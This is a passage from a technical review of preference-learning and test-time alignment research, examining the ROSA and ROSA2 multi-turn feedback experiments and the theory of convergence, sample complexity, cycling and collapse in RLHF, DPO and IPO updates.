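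One of the sample conversations suggests that some of the improvement comes simply from finishing answers in the required format. The problem asks for the polar coordinates of the point (0, 3). In its first response, the model works out the right answer, (3, π/2), but the text breaks off before the model puts it in the box that the checker requires, so the checker rejects it. Without updates, the model reaches the right answer again on the second turn and fails again. With ROSA, it puts the answer in a box on the third turn. It is unclear how many of the other gains are of this kind.

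Feedback on individual reasoning steps helped more than feedback on whole answers. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 judged each step and ROSA penalised only the flawed one, the small model solved 60.4% of the problems, and the average number of turns fell from 6.9 to 5.8. This fits the one-step theorem, in which rejecting a more probable text brings a larger gain. A step of 30 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 4%, compared with 10⁻²³ for the 500-token answer. However, the judge's feedback also located the mistake, unlike a bare "wrong answer", so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of probability.

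### Compared with simply trying again

Any model given ten turns has ten chances to answer correctly, so the natural control is to draw ten fresh answers to the original question and check each with the same program. Wei and colleagues compare ROSA with best-of-10 sampling but do not state how they chose the best answer. The comparison would be close to this control if the checker chose it, but if the model voted or ranked its own answers, ROSA would have had feedback that the sampling baseline lacked.

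In the ROSA2 paper, Wei and colleagues drew sixteen independent answers to each MATH problem from Qwen3-8B and took a vote, which was right on 67.8% of problems. ROSA solved 62.2%. So for this model, ROSA's feedback and updates together solved fewer problems than sampling without feedback, although sampling took about sixteen times as long as a single answer. The vote didn't use the checker. Checking the same sixteen answers would have solved at least as many problems, because a vote can be right only if at least one answer is. ROSA2 solved 80.8%, more than the vote.

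More attempts within the same conversation add little. Sampling four responses per turn instead of one raised the small model's accuracy from 50.2% to 52.6%. Fresh attempts may do better because the model's earlier mistakes are not in its context.

### What the divergence of 0.001 measures

Wei and colleagues report an average KL divergence of 0.001 after ten updates to the small model, which suggests almost no drift, but they do not state what text they measured it on. Besides the general-knowledge test, they tried the updated model on Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and it predicted the text almost exactly as well as before.

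The figure cannot describe whole answers to the mathematics problems. If it did, and no earlier update had moved the model further, the nine turns after the first update would contribute a divergence of at most 0.009, since the divergences at each turn add up over a conversation. By Pinsker's inequality, the chance of solving a problem could then differ by at most 6.7 percentage points with and without updates. The measured difference was 25.2 points.

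The 0.001 is therefore probably an average per token, a measurement on unrelated text, or both. An average of 0.001 per token adds up to 0.5 over 500 tokens, which would allow a difference of 50 points. The experiment is reassuring about general knowledge, but it doesn't show how far the policy drifts on the problem under discussion.

### ROSA2 and the disagreement between the papers

ROSA2 rewrites the user's message as well as updating the parameters. On MATH, it raised Qwen3-8B's score from 50.0% to 80.8% and cut the average number of turns from 7.2 to 4.4. Wei and colleagues describe this as a 40% reduction compared with ROSA, but ROSA averaged 6.3 turns, so the reduction is 30%. The 40% figure fits the comparison with the baseline. Rewriting alone reached 63.4%, slightly more than ROSA, which only updates the parameters, and both scored well below the combination.

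Both papers report MATH results for the baseline and ROSA, using models with the same names and the same ten-turn limit.

| Model | ROSA paper: baseline | ROSA paper: ROSA | ROSA2 paper: baseline | ROSA2 paper: ROSA | ROSA2 paper: ROSA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 13.4% | 30.4% | 23.0% | 29.2% | 40.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.0% | 50.2% | 19.6% | 66.2% | 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.0% | 63.4% | 47.0% | 63.4% | 68.4% |
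| Qwen3-8B | 55.8% | 65.8% | 50.0% | 62.2% | 80.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 5.2% | 7.8% | 27.6% | 37.8% | 54.2% |

ROSA beats the baseline in every row, but the size of the gain differs between the two papers. For Qwen3-0.6B the gain is 25 points in one paper and 47 in the other, and for Qwen2.5-0.5B it is 17 and 6. The DeepSeek baseline differs by 22 points between the papers, more than twice ROSA's gain in either. The Qwen2.5-7B figures match exactly, although the ROSA paper labels the model as instruction-tuned and the ROSA2 results table labels it as a base model. Over five random seeds, Qwen3-8B's scores had a standard deviation of 5.3 points for the baseline and 0.9 for ROSA. Chance could explain the difference between its two baselines, but probably not the larger gaps elsewhere in the table, which presumably reflect differences in set-up.

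Correction uplift is even harder to compare. The ROSA paper defines it as the share of first-turn failures that the model later solves, and reports 23.0% for Qwen3-8B on MATH without updates. The ROSA2 paper reports 70.0% for the same model. Its appendix repeats the first definition, but a table caption defines uplift as the share of *solved* problems that needed more than one turn. The numbers fit the caption's definition. The model answered 15.8% of problems correctly at the first attempt and 50.0% in the end, so later turns account for 68% of its successes, while it recovered from only 41% of its first-turn failures. Under the caption's definition, a model that fails every problem at first and then solves only one scores 100%.

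ROSA2's parameter updates shrink steadily over ten turns, but this is also weak evidence of convergence, because the formula for ROSA's step doesn't make the step shrink to zero as the policy nears its target. The updates may be shrinking because the solver stops early, or because the problems that last until the tenth turn differ from the rest.

### Tests with preferences instead of right answers

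An experiment with ALOE, a benchmark of simulated users, comes closer to aligning a model with one person. Wei and colleagues had Qwen3-8B talk to 100 personas for ten turns each without showing it their descriptions. GPT-5.6 rated how well each reply suited the persona on a scale from 1 to 5, and ROSA converted the rating into a reward between −1 and +1. The model started at 2.93 with or without updates. By turn 4 it had reached 4.33 with ROSA and 3.21 without, and by turn 10 the scores were 4.99 and 4.70. ROSA mainly helped the model adapt faster, since the scores from ordinary conversation nearly caught up.

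The theorem does not cover this case, because many of the rewards are positive, and a positive reward can move a policy away from its target. Wei and colleagues checked GPT-5.6's ratings against human ones only for mathematics, where it agreed with the majority of five annotators on all 50 responses. They did not check its ratings of the personas, so a rise in those ratings shows only that the trained model learned to produce responses that GPT-5.6 rates highly.

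### When the user reveals the task bit by bit

Both ROSA papers cite evidence that language models perform badly in long conversations, mainly from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025). That study split the instructions for fully specified tasks into pieces and revealed them over several turns. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance fell by an average of 39%. The models lost some ability, but mostly they became less reliable, and they did not recover after going wrong.

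In the terms of the theorems, this is the effect of a changing prompt. If the chance of an acceptable answer falls by 39%, the divergence from the acceptable set rises by 0.49. This rise is larger than the gain from an exact update in the four-answer example, which came from rejecting a mistake with probability 0.5.

ROSA's mathematics experiments do not test whether parameter updates repair this damage, because they state the whole problem in the first message and later messages add only that the answer was wrong. A proper test would need matched versions of each task. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), which studies systems that look up documents before they answer, uses three versions: the original question, all the clues in one message, and the clues one at a time. The drop in performance from the first version to the second measures the effect of rewording, and the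 further drop to the third measures the effect of spreading the task over turns.

Other researchers have reduced the damage without any updates during the conversation. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that deleting the model's earlier responses partly restores performance on multi-turn mathematics. Otherwise, a detail the model invents early can spread through later turns. ROSA's protocol keeps every failed answer in the prompt, so part of its gain may come from offsetting harm that deletion would remove with less computation. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the damage to a growing misreading of the user's intent and restores much of the performance by rewriting the user's input, which resembles the part that ROSA2 adds to ROSA. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) lists further remedies, including reinforcement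 learning with a curriculum and resetting the context.

Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, train the model before the conversation. A copy that sees the task spread over several turns learns to respond like a teacher copy that sees the whole task at once. Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters then reached 92% to 100% of their single-turn performance. These models evidently already had the missing skill and recovered it without user feedback.

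### Learning from real conversations

ROSA normally discards its updates after each task, but Wei and colleagues kept them in one experiment on difficult programming tasks. Qwen3-8B solved 3% of the tasks without updates, 14% with updates discarded after each task, and 16% with updates kept. When it also learned from its successes, it solved 19%. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning within a task, and keeping the updates for later tasks added only two percentage points.

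WildFeedback, a system by Shi and colleagues that Wei and colleagues cite, takes the second route much further. It turns feedback from live users into a preference dataset and then fine-tunes a model on it, so people's own reactions replace the stock message and the answer key. A guarantee for this kind of training would have to account for a target that serves many users and for feedback on responses from an earlier version of the model. Wei and colleagues warn that the errors in the training data may not match those the model makes later. The ROSA bound does not apply to such training because it covers a single conversation with one acceptable set.

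### Where the knowledge runs out

Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on GPQA-diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, fell from 12.2% to 9.1% when ROSA updated the output layer with right-or-wrong feedback. That is a drop of about six questions. With a language model as judge, accuracy rose slightly, to 13.2%. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 41.2% to 69.1% with right-or-wrong feedback.

The larger model's gain may come partly from elimination, because GPQA questions normally have four options. If Wei and colleagues kept that format, anyone who remembered which options the checker had rejected would find the answer by the fourth turn without knowing any science. The smaller model scored lower after ten turns than a single random guess would, so it was probably failing to give valid answers.

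ROSA2 has a similar limit. Wei and colleagues found that progress stalled on multilingual competition problems when the model lacked the relevant concepts in the problem's language, and on programming tasks that required little-known libraries. They conclude that the method draws out abilities the model already has and does not replace looking up information.

The theorems lead to the same conclusion. If β = 1 and acceptable answers start with a combined probability of one in a million, that probability is still below 2.2% after ten correct rejections with exact updates, even if every rejection is as informative as possible.

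## How much noisy feedback does convergence take?

The convergence rates for the preference game assume that the preference probabilities are known. A developer has to estimate them from a finite number of choices, each of which is partly random. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people pick a response whose reward is higher by 0.1 only 52.5% of the time.

A developer can estimate the reward difference between two nearly equal responses by collecting n comparisons and finding the difference that makes the observed choices most probable. The standard error of this maximum-likelihood estimate is about 2/√n. Ten comparisons, one per turn of a long conversation, give a standard error of 0.63. With β = 0.1, an error of that size changes the odds between the two responses by a factor of more than 500. Ten thousand comparisons reduce the standard error to 0.02 and the factor to 1.2.

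Most algorithms with proven guarantees repeatedly collect comparisons, fit a reward to all the data so far, and put that reward into the closed-form solution with a fixed reference policy. Their target is the reweighted policy for the true reward.

### Regret is accumulated divergence

For the reweighted target π*, the shortfall of a policy π in one round is β D(π‖π*). *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) also derives this identity. Regret over T rounds is therefore β times the sum of the divergences D(π_t‖π*), so dividing a regret bound by βT bounds the average divergence per round. The one-step theorem for rejections uses the divergence in the opposite order, with the target first.

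The order of the two policies in the divergence matters less here than it does for rejections, because the reweighted target gives some probability to every response that the reference policy can produce, and the two divergences are nearly equal once the policies are close. If the target gives two responses probability 0.5 each and the policy gives them 0.55 and 0.45, both divergences are 0.0050. The identity doesn't help when the target excludes unacceptable responses, because D(π‖π*) is then infinite.

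### Why regret can grow like log T

Suppose the estimated reward is the true reward plus an error e(y). The resulting policy is proportional to π*(y) exp(e(y)/β), so its shortfall is

J(π*) − J(π) = E_π[e] − β log E_π*[exp(e/β)].

For small errors, the first term is approximately the average error under π* plus Var(e)/β, where Var(e) is the variance of the error over responses drawn from π*. The second term subtracts the same average plus Var(e)/(2β). What remains is

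J(π*) − J(π) ≈ Var(e)/(2β).

The shortfall is quadratic in the error, so halving the error cuts the shortfall to a quarter. Without a KL penalty, the best policy always gives the top-scoring response. If an error reverses the order of two scores, that policy loses the whole gap between them, which can be as large as the error.

With enough relevant data, the error after t comparisons is proportional to 1/√t and the squared error to 1/t. The sum of 1/t over T rounds grows like log T, while the sum of 1/√t grows like 2√T. As T rises from 10,000 to a million, the first sum grows from 9.8 to 14.4 and the second from 199 to 1,999.

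For two equally good responses to one prompt, the expected divergence after t comparisons is about 1/(2β²t). Reducing it to 0.02 takes about 25 comparisons at β = 1 and 2,500 at β = 0.1. Halving β quadruples the number of comparisons needed, because the policy magnifies every reward error by 1/β.

### Four analyses and their constants

Early proofs did not use the quadratic shortfall. Xiong and colleagues gave the first analysis of the KL-regularised objective with human comparisons, assuming the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. Their online algorithm draws one response from the current best policy and the other from an "enhancer", a policy chosen to make the comparison as informative as possible. The number of samples it needs to bring the shortfall below ε is proportional to d²/ε², the usual rate for learning without a KL penalty.

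In *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) reduced the dependence on ε to 1/ε. Their two-stage algorithm first collects comparisons from the reference policy until every reward error is below about β. The policy fitted to these data then gives each response a probability within a constant factor of its probability under the target, so it is a good source of data for the second stage. The developer changes the sampling policy only once, which is convenient when people provide the labels.

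They also proved that some problems with N candidate rewards require a number of comparisons proportional to the smaller of log N/(βε) and log N/ε². The faster rate therefore applies only when ε is below β. By the regret identity, a shortfall of β corresponds to a divergence of 1, so the KL penalty speeds up learning only once the policy is fairly close to the target.

In *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) made the next advance, in exploration, by adding a bonus to each response's estimated reward. The bonus is larger for responses with less data, so that with high probability the estimate plus the bonus is at least the true reward for every response. They prove that the shortfall is at most 1/β times the squared overestimate, averaged over responses from the current policy. That policy also collects the next data, so large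 overestimates soon shrink for the responses it gives often. Their proof covers numerical scores, and they state that it extends readily to comparisons.

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) showed that logarithmic regret does not require the bonus. The algorithm uses the latest reward estimate as it is. The KL penalty keeps the policy random, so "greedy" sampling does not always give the top-scoring response. In every round, one response comes from the current policy and the other from the reference policy.

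The reference provides enough exploration because the target cannot be too far from it. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the target gives each response at most exp(1/β) times its reference probability. This factor, which also appears in the regret bound, is 2.7 at β = 1, about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 485 million at β = 0.05.

| | Feedback | Source of exploration | Samples or regret, up to logarithms of N |
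|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | Comparisons | A second policy chosen for informativeness | d²/ε² samples |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | Comparisons | The reference, then an intermediate policy | e^B · (D²/β² + 1/(βε)) samples |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2025 | Numerical scores | A bonus for uncertainty | (d/β) · log T regret |
| Wu and colleagues | Comparisons | The reference | exp(1/β) · d · log T regret |

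In the second row, B is the largest possible reward and D² measures how poorly the reference covers the candidate rewards. The factor e^B arises because when people almost always prefer one response, another such choice gives little information about how large the reward difference is. In the last two rows, d is the eluder dimension, which measures how long new responses can keep exposing disagreements between candidate rewards that fit the earlier data. For a linear reward, d is roughly the number of features. If each of 7,000 responses has its own unrelated reward, d is at least about 7,000.

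Wu and colleagues also give an explicit number of comparisons for offline learning. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate rewards, the data come from the reference, and the developer wants a divergence of at most 0.02 with 95% probability. Their theorem guarantees this with about 60,000 comparisons at β = 1 and 4 × 10¹⁴ at β = 0.1. The 2024 lower bound for β = 0.1 is around 35,000, up to a constant. Much of this gap may come from the proof, and Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary.

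In their simulations, which used six possible responses and β = 1, greedy sampling had only slightly more regret than methods with a bonus. But the exponential factor is just 2.7 at that setting, so these results do not settle the question.

The same paper proves logarithmic regret for the preference game, where earlier results implied regret of order √T. Its algorithm estimates the preference probabilities and plays the equilibrium of the estimated game. Regret here measures how badly the policy does against its strongest opponent, so the identity between regret and divergence does not carry over directly.

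### Finding the best response is easier

If a user always takes the model's highest-scoring response, the model only has to identify the best response, not learn the whole target distribution. Kang therefore studies "temperature-zero regret", the reward lost by choosing the response with the highest estimated reward instead of the one with the highest true reward.

This loss can vanish much sooner. Suppose β = 1 and one response has a reward 1 higher than another. After 25 comparisons, the estimate has a 0.7% chance of ranking the two incorrectly, and the policy's expected divergence from the target is about 0.02. After 75 comparisons, the chance of an incorrect ranking is about 0.001%, but the expected divergence has only fallen to 0.007.

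Kang proves that the total temperature-zero regret of greedy online learning stays below a fixed limit however long the process runs. For offline data from the reference, the expected loss falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. In simulations with six responses, greedy learning found the best response in almost every context well before round 100.

The theorem assumes that, under every candidate reward, the best response beats all the others by a minimum margin. Kang defends this by arguing that people cannot reliably distinguish nearly equal responses. The assumption is still doubtful for text, because two wordings of the same correct answer could have almost equal rewards. The fixed limit can also be huge. For pairwise comparisons of responses whose rewards are within 0.5 of their average, it contains a factor of exp(4/β), which is about 2 × 10¹⁷ at β = 0.1.

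### Tasks with several steps

For tasks with H steps, Zhao and colleagues prove a regret bound proportional to (H²/β) · d · log T, where d is now the sum of the eluder dimensions at each step. The proof replaces the optimal policy with the learned one, one step at a time. Each replacement adds a squared error, as in the single-step case, but that error includes mistakes in estimating the value of all later steps. If every step is equally complex, d grows in proportion to H, so the bound for ten steps is about 1,000 times the bound for one, the same factor as in the worst case for MTPO.

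In an earlier multi-turn analysis by Xiong, Shi and others (2024), the algorithm learned from preferences between whole sequences, and its regret grew like √T. The faster result needs a numerical reward at every step, which a conversation with a person seldom supplies. It also assumes that the set of candidate value functions is closed under backward planning, meaning that computing the value one step earlier from any candidate for the next step gives another candidate. Nobody knows whether a language model's value estimates have this property.

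### Waiting for the right answer to appear

All these rates depend on the sampled responses being informative. Suppose the base model gives the right answer to a question once in 10,000 samples. Each comparison contains two responses, so the right answer first appears after about 5,000 comparisons on average. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the developer needs about 15,000 comparisons. Until it appears, the feedback shows only which wrong answers people prefer.

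Seeing the right answer once isn't enough to estimate its reward. Suppose its reward is 1 higher than every wrong answer's. Estimating this difference with a standard error of about 0.23 takes 100 comparisons between a right answer and a wrong one. How much sampling it takes to get those comparisons depends on the policy that writes the responses. The table assumes β = 0.1, for which the target policy gives the right answer 69% of the time.

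| Sampling policy | Chance of the right answer | Pairs with one right and one wrong answer | Comparisons needed for 100 such pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.01% | 0.02% | 500,000 |
| After estimating the reward difference as 0.6 | 3.9% | 7.5% | 1,300 |
| Target policy | 69% | 43% | 230 |

These rows differ in coverage. A first estimate makes the next comparisons nearly 400 times as informative, even though it is 40% too low. The improvement depends on β. At β = 1, even the target gives the right answer fewer than three times in 10,000, so sampling from it would hardly help.

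In the 2024 analysis by Zhao and colleagues, the coefficient D² has a similar role. It compares the largest squared disagreement between two candidate rewards on any single response with their average squared disagreement on responses from the reference. If two candidates differ only on the right answer, D² is at least 10,000 for direct scores. At β = 0.1, the first stage then takes about a million samples, times log N and other constants. This requirement doesn't apply again in the second stage.

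Large developers collect data on this scale, though they spread it over many prompts. Xiong and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 2 project, which started with 1.5 million existing comparisons and gathered another 1.4 million as the model changed.

### Sampling from the current model

In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analyse how coverage changes during training with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO, introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, does not need a separate reward model. It substitutes β log(π/π_ref) for the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the policy π to make the observed choices most probable. In the on-policy version, the current model writes a new batch of response pairs in every round, while π_ref remains the original reference.

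The theorem covers policies of the form π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(θ·φ(y)), where φ(y) lists known features of the response and θ holds the adjustable weights. Coverage is the largest factor by which any combination of features varies more under the target policy than under the sampling policy. It is at most exp(2r), where r is the distance between the current weights and the target's, so moving closer to the target also improves the data.

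In simplified form, if a round starts at distance r and uses n comparisons, the squared distance afterwards is at most a constant times exp(2r)/n. The table uses a constant of 1, a starting distance of 5 and 1,000 comparisons per round.

| Round | Distance before | Coverage factor | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 22,000 | 4.69 |
| 2 | 4.69 | 11,900 | 3.45 |
| 3 | 3.45 | 1,000 | 1.00 |
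| 4 | 1.00 | 7.4 | 0.086 |
| 5 | 0.086 | 1.2 | 0.034 |

The five rounds use 5,000 comparisons in total. With data from the initial policy alone, the coverage factor would stay at 22,000, and reaching the same bound would take about 19 million comparisons. Rounds of 800 comparisons would not guarantee progress, because the bound after the first round would be 5.2, worse than the starting distance. The minimum batch size that guarantees progress is called the coverage threshold.

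Kim and colleagues prove that, above the threshold, the distance shrinks geometrically with the number of rounds, down to a floor set by the batch size n. The floor on the squared distance is proportional to 1/n, so the total number of comparisons needed to reach a distance of ε still grows like 1/ε². On-policy sampling helps by removing the initial coverage factor from this term. The squared distance also bounds the KL divergence between the policy and the target, in either order.

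In offline learning, where all n pairs come from the initial policy, the expected divergence D(π*‖π) is provably at least proportional to the coverage factor divided by n, up to a ceiling that depends on the number of features. This lower bound applies to every method of learning from those pairs, but only in the worst case. An initial policy that already covers the target well does not have this disadvantage. Both offline and on-policy learning also need an initial batch large enough to contain informative responses, so on-policy sampling still has to wait for the right answer to appear.

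The constants in the theorem are large. For ten features, a starting distance of 5 and β = 0.2, the factor multiplying exp(2r)/n is at least seven million, not counting a further logarithm. The theorem explains why better data and better policies can reinforce each other, but it doesn't give a usable batch size.

The analysis suggests how to divide a labelling budget. Under a slightly stronger assumption about coverage, a developer can use a large first batch, smaller batches as coverage improves, and a large final batch for precision. Kim and colleagues also propose drawing half of each batch from a fixed mixture of responses designed to vary every feature. This method removes the dependence on initial coverage and needs only two rounds. However, the developer must know the features and solve a design problem for every prompt.

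### What the experiments found

Kim and colleagues first compared on-policy and offline DPO on summarising Reddit posts, training a small Pythia model with a larger reward model as the annotator. The on-policy version improved substantially over five rounds. The offline version, which made five passes over the first round's data, levelled off early and sometimes got worse after the first pass.

They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for general chat. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each model won against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for response length. Before this training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct won 32.0%.

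| Method | Offline, final | On-policy, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.3 | 39.8 | 43.2 | 45.4 | |
| Preference distillation | 36.5 | 37.9 | 41.4 | 44.0 | |
| REBEL | 33.9 | 40.8 | 43.0 | 43.8 | 42.9 |
| REBEL with calibrated rewards | | 39.0 | 42.2 | 42.7 | 44.1 |

Preference distillation trains on the reward model's estimated preference probabilities instead of single choices. REBEL fits the policy to differences in reward scores and updates the reference policy each round. REBEL's score fell after the third round, while the calibrated version that subtracts the reward already built into the policy kept improving. With exact scores, sampling error can fall as 1/n instead of 1/√n, but the reward model's error remains.

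On-policy DPO finished 4.1 points ahead of offline DPO. It gained 7.9, 3.3 and 2.3 points in successive rounds. These gains are compatible with geometric convergence but are weak evidence for it, because there were only three rounds and a win rate against another model does not measure divergence from the target.

The summarisation experiment also gave the on-policy version five batches of labels and the offline version only one, so part of the on-policy version's advantage may come from having more labels. A fairer test would give the offline version five different batches from the initial model, so that only the source of the responses differed.

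### When the premises fail

These results, except those for the preference-game version of greedy sampling, assume that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. If people's preferences form a cycle, the best-fitting reward depends on which pairs the algorithm compares, so changing the sampling policy changes the apparent target. The chat and summarisation experiments may not have met the Bradley-Terry assumption, since their labels came from reward scores. If the higher score always wins, repeated comparisons reveal the ranking but not how far apart the scores are.

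Convergence also requires the candidate rewards or policies to include the true one. If the best available reward rates one of two equally good responses 0.2 higher than the other, then with β = 0.1 the policy gives that response 88% probability instead of 50%. The divergence stays at 0.33 no matter how many comparisons are collected, so regret grows in proportion to T. An annotator with a consistent bias has the same effect, because the policy approaches the annotator's target instead of the user's.

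Allowing more candidates reduces this risk but weakens the guarantee, because the bounds contain log N, where N is the number of candidates. For a reward model with 100 million parameters of 16 bits each, log N could be as large as 1.1 billion. Xiong and colleagues point out that the complexity of the reward matters here, not that of the language model, and that small models can score simple qualities such as politeness. This helps only when the user's preferences are equally simple.

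Most of the proofs assume the algorithm can sample exactly from the closed-form policy. Rejection sampling can do this by drawing responses from the reference policy and keeping each with a probability that depends on its reward. Xiong and colleagues calculate that, with β = 0.1 and a typical response scoring 1 below the best, fewer than one response in 20,000 is kept. They therefore lower β in stages and train a new model at each. With eleven stages, the acceptance rate rises to about 40% per stage, but each trained model only approximates the policy that the next stage should start from.

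## When do repeated updates cycle or collapse instead of converging?

On-policy sampling improves the data as the model improves, but its guarantees assume a fixed reference policy. Many developers also periodically replace the reference with the latest model. That model then generates the next responses to compare and serves as the reference for the next KL penalty. Even with exact updates and perfectly known preferences, the policy can then cycle forever or collapse onto a single response.

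### The update rule

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse the loop for Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a method that needs no hidden rewards. IPO scores each response by its chance of beating a response drawn from a sampling distribution μ, then maximises the average score minus the usual KL penalty. Two settings between 0 and 1 connect one round to the next:

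- The share of on-policy sampling, λ, determines who writes the competing responses: μ_t = λπ_t + (1 − λ)π₀, where π₀ is a fixed source.
- The degree of reference refresh, α, determines how far the reference follows the current policy. The reference is proportional to π_t^α · π_ref^(1−α), so it is fixed at α = 0 and fully moving at α = 1.

The exact update is

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^α · π_ref(y)^(1−α) · exp( P(y preferred to μ_t)/β ).

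### A cycle that never settles

Suppose answer 1 always beats answer 2, 2 always beats 3, and 3 always beats 1. The only equilibrium of the unregularised game is the balanced policy, which gives each answer probability 1/3. Let the current policy be (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), with β = 1, a fully moving reference and only on-policy samples. The three answers then score 0.50, 0.45 and 0.55. Answer 3 scores highest because it beats answer 1, the most common answer.

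| Updates | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | D(balanced‖current) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.0095 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.285 | 0.315 | 0.0102 |
| 4 | 0.364 | 0.261 | 0.375 | 0.0130 |
| 12 | 0.238 | 0.401 | 0.361 | 0.0242 |
| 20 | 0.436 | 0.353 | 0.210 | 0.0444 |

The most probable answer changes from 1 to 3, then to 2, then back to 1, and the policy moves further from balance at every step. An update moves the policy closer to a target only if the target has a higher average score than the current policy. Here the target is the balanced policy, which beats every policy exactly half the time. Every policy also beats itself half the time, so the two averages are always equal. Each update therefore increases the divergence between the balanced policy and the current one, whatever the value of β, though a larger β slows the increase. The divergence grows without bound,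 so the probability of at least one answer eventually gets close to zero.

### What a fixed anchor prevents

Near the balanced policy, each update multiplies the deviation from balance by α and adds a push at right angles to it. The relative size of this push is λa/(√3·β), where a is the amount by which the winning probability in the cycle exceeds 1/2. By Pythagoras, the squared deviation, and with it the divergence, is multiplied by

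α² + λ²a²/(3β²).

Chen and colleagues prove that if this factor is above 1, a policy that starts near, but not at, the balanced policy oscillates without converging. Their proposition assumes a < 1/2, but the same calculation works for the certain wins in the example, where a = 1/2. The table shows the factor for on-policy sampling.

| Refresh α | β | (1 − α)β | Factor per update |
|---|---|---|---|
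| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.08 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.89 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 8.3 |

When the reference moves fully with the policy, nothing shrinks the existing deviation, so any push increases it. One update from (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) with a fixed, balanced reference and β = 1 instead reduces the divergence from 0.0095 to 0.0008.

The last row shows that a fixed reference is not enough if β is small, because the policy then changes too much in response to each opponent. Setting π_{t+1} equal to π_t in the update rule shows that, with on-policy sampling, the policy can stop changing only at the regularised equilibrium with KL coefficient (1 − α)β. The second and fourth rows therefore share an equilibrium, but only the second converges to it, because it takes smaller steps. Chen and colleagues recommend a smaller α for stability, which is sound at a given β. A developer who wants a particular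 equilibrium does better to raise α and β together, keeping (1 − α)β fixed.

They also prove convergence from any starting policy, for any preferences, if

α + λ‖A‖/(2β) < 1,

where A is the matrix of win probabilities minus 1/2 and ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. For the three-answer cycle with a fixed reference and on-policy sampling, β must exceed 0.43. Without knowledge of the preferences, the guarantee requires a β that grows with the number of responses, and for 7,000 responses it is about 1,750. Koriyama and Liang's condition for repeated best replies covers the same fixed-reference case and needs only β above 1/2, however many responses there are.

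### What the anchor costs

Regularisation makes the updates stable, but the equilibrium they reach depends on the reference. If the reference gives the three answers probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the equilibrium at regularisation strength (1 − α)β = 1 is about (0.78, 0.07, 0.14). A competitor who always gave answer 3 would beat this policy 85% of the time. With (1 − α)β = 0.1, the equilibrium is about (0.39, 0.19, 0.42), and the best competitor wins 60% of the time. Weaker regularisation gives a better policy in the original game, but requires smaller steps and more of them.

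Reducing the on-policy share λ also weakens the push, but it introduces a different bias because the policy then learns to beat a mixture that includes the fixed source π₀, which may no longer resemble anything the model produces.

### Collapse when preferences agree

Repeated updates cycle only when preferences conflict. When people's choices fit a single ranking, the same loop can instead collapse onto the top response. Chen and colleagues study strongly transitive preferences, for which a response's chance of winning never falls as the gap in rank widens, as is always true in the Bradley-Terry model. They prove that with α = 1, the probability of the top response approaches 1 and the entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability, falls to zero.

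For α below 1, the update rule gives the limit directly. The log odds between two responses settle at

log(reference odds) + (difference in scores) / ((1 − α)β).

This example again has two responses with equal reference probabilities. People prefer the better one 73% of the time, so its score is 0.23 higher. The table uses β = 1.

| Refresh α | Limiting probability of the better response | Entropy (maximum 0.69) |
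|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 91% | 0.30 |
| 0.95 | 99% | 0.05 |
| 1 | 100% | 0 |

A refresh of 0.9 eventually has the same effect as ten rounds with a fully moving reference. The resulting concentration does little harm if the 73% reflects one person's inconsistent judgement of a better answer. But if 27% of users really prefer the other response, the collapsed policy almost never gives it to them.

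### What the sampling changes

Chen and colleagues list on-policy sampling among the causes of collapse, and in their theorem λ multiplies the concentrating term. The update rule has no such factor, since λ affects only which opponents a response is compared with. Suppose three responses have Bradley-Terry rewards of 3, 1 and 0. Comparing them with only the best response, instead of a uniform mixture of the three, widens the score gap between the first two from 0.33 to 0.38 but narrows the gap between the last two from 0.18 to 0.07. More on-policy sampling can therefore make a policy more or less concentrated. In the paper's appendix, it slightly raised the final entropy on average.

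The sampling distribution can also determine which response ranks first. Suppose response 1 beats both 2 and 3 with probability 0.55, while response 2 beats 3 with probability 0.95. Under uniform sampling, response 2 has the higher average score (0.63 against 0.53), although most people prefer response 1 to it. Response 1 scores higher only if response 3 makes up less than a ninth of the samples. Chen and colleagues prove that for every fixed sampling distribution, there are preferences under which a response that beats all others fails to rank first. When such a response exists, some sampling distribution ranks it first, but choosing that distribution requires knowing the preferences.

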